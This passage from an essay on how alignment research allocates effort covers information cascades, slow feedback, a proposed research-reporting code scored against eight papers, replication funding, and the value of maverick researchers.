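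Slow feedback makes all these mistakes last longer. A field that follows the wrong leader loses only a few weeks if a decisive test comes every month. If the test takes ten years, and the field keeps growing at McAleese's estimate of 21 per cent a year, it will have almost seven times as many people by the time researchers discover the mistake. Since alignment researchers get quick feedback only on the early steps of a theory of impact, they may be good at correcting each other about a probe or a debate protocol but much worse at correcting a shared belief about which agenda matters most.

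### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to ask people what they think before they hear anyone else's opinion. A funder could collect its advisers' scores before they discuss an application, and the organisers of a summit could poll guests before recommending any memos. In the cascade example, this reduces the error rate from 25 per cent to under 3 per cent. It works less well for newcomers, who arrive over many years and have usually read a lot about the popular agendas before anyone asks for their opinion. It also can't help if the advisers all learned their views from the same people, as MATS suspected some of its own advisers had.

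Making more evidence public would help newcomers directly. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for alignment research, with stricter requirements for claims that matter more. For early conceptual ideas, researchers would mainly have to label conjectures clearly and record what is uncertain. For experimental claims "used to steer research agendas", they would have to set out their analysis in advance, report failures as well as successes and publish what others need to repeat the work. Claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk would also need an independent team to reproduce them or try to break them. Researchers could withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive material, but would have to state publicly what kind of material it was, why they withheld it and when they would reconsider.

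The code would give a student choosing an agenda some of the private evidence she now lacks, especially about failures. When Navaie scored eight influential alignment papers against it, all eight got zero for full reporting and zero for a structured account of uncertainty. One of them was the 2017 paper that introduced OpenAI's work on human feedback. These scores are rough. Navaie chose the papers, and a second coder checked only three of them. Navaie also writes in the summary that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but reports group averages as high as 1 out of 2. Navaie calls the code a proposal that still needs testing.

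The code would also be expensive, and a company that adopted it alone would pay for checks that its competitors avoided. Navaie therefore suggests that conferences or regulators require it, or that funders set aside 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. If Coefficient Giving had done this with the $351 million it committed in 2025, those teams would have had between $18 million and $35 million. That could pay for many replications, and it would give ambitious people a reason to look for mistakes in popular work. Some researchers would treat the code as a form to fill in, so Navaie would also use a lottery to choose some claims for outside checking.

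Better evidence doesn't by itself produce a better spread of researchers. If careful replications showed that A was more promising than B, Kitcher's ten researchers would have even more reason to crowd into A. The code covers how people support their claims, not how many should work on each agenda. Someone still has to make room for the smaller agenda, as MATS did when it gave fewer places to interpretability and UK AISI did when it chose areas it thought the field underrated. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, likewise argues that institutions inside and outside science affect the division of labour, so a good one doesn't depend only on an invisible hand.

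There is also a case for supporting mavericks, researchers who like to go their own way. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) simulated scientists exploring a range of approaches and found that mavericks spurred followers to produce more. They concluded that a mixture of mavericks and followers is ideal in many areas of research. Following others is therefore less of a fault than it may seem, because somebody has to develop what the mavericks find.

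Protecting a small agenda is worthwhile only if it has a reasonable chance of success. Suppose B had at most a 3 per cent chance, instead of 30. Moving three people to it would then lower the field's overall chance of success from 58 to 56 per cent, and moving even one would lower it very slightly. A funder who wants variety therefore has to judge which unpopular agendas are merely neglected and which people have good reason to avoid. Several funders with separate advisers would be less likely to all make the same mistake, if each decides before learning what the others have turned down.
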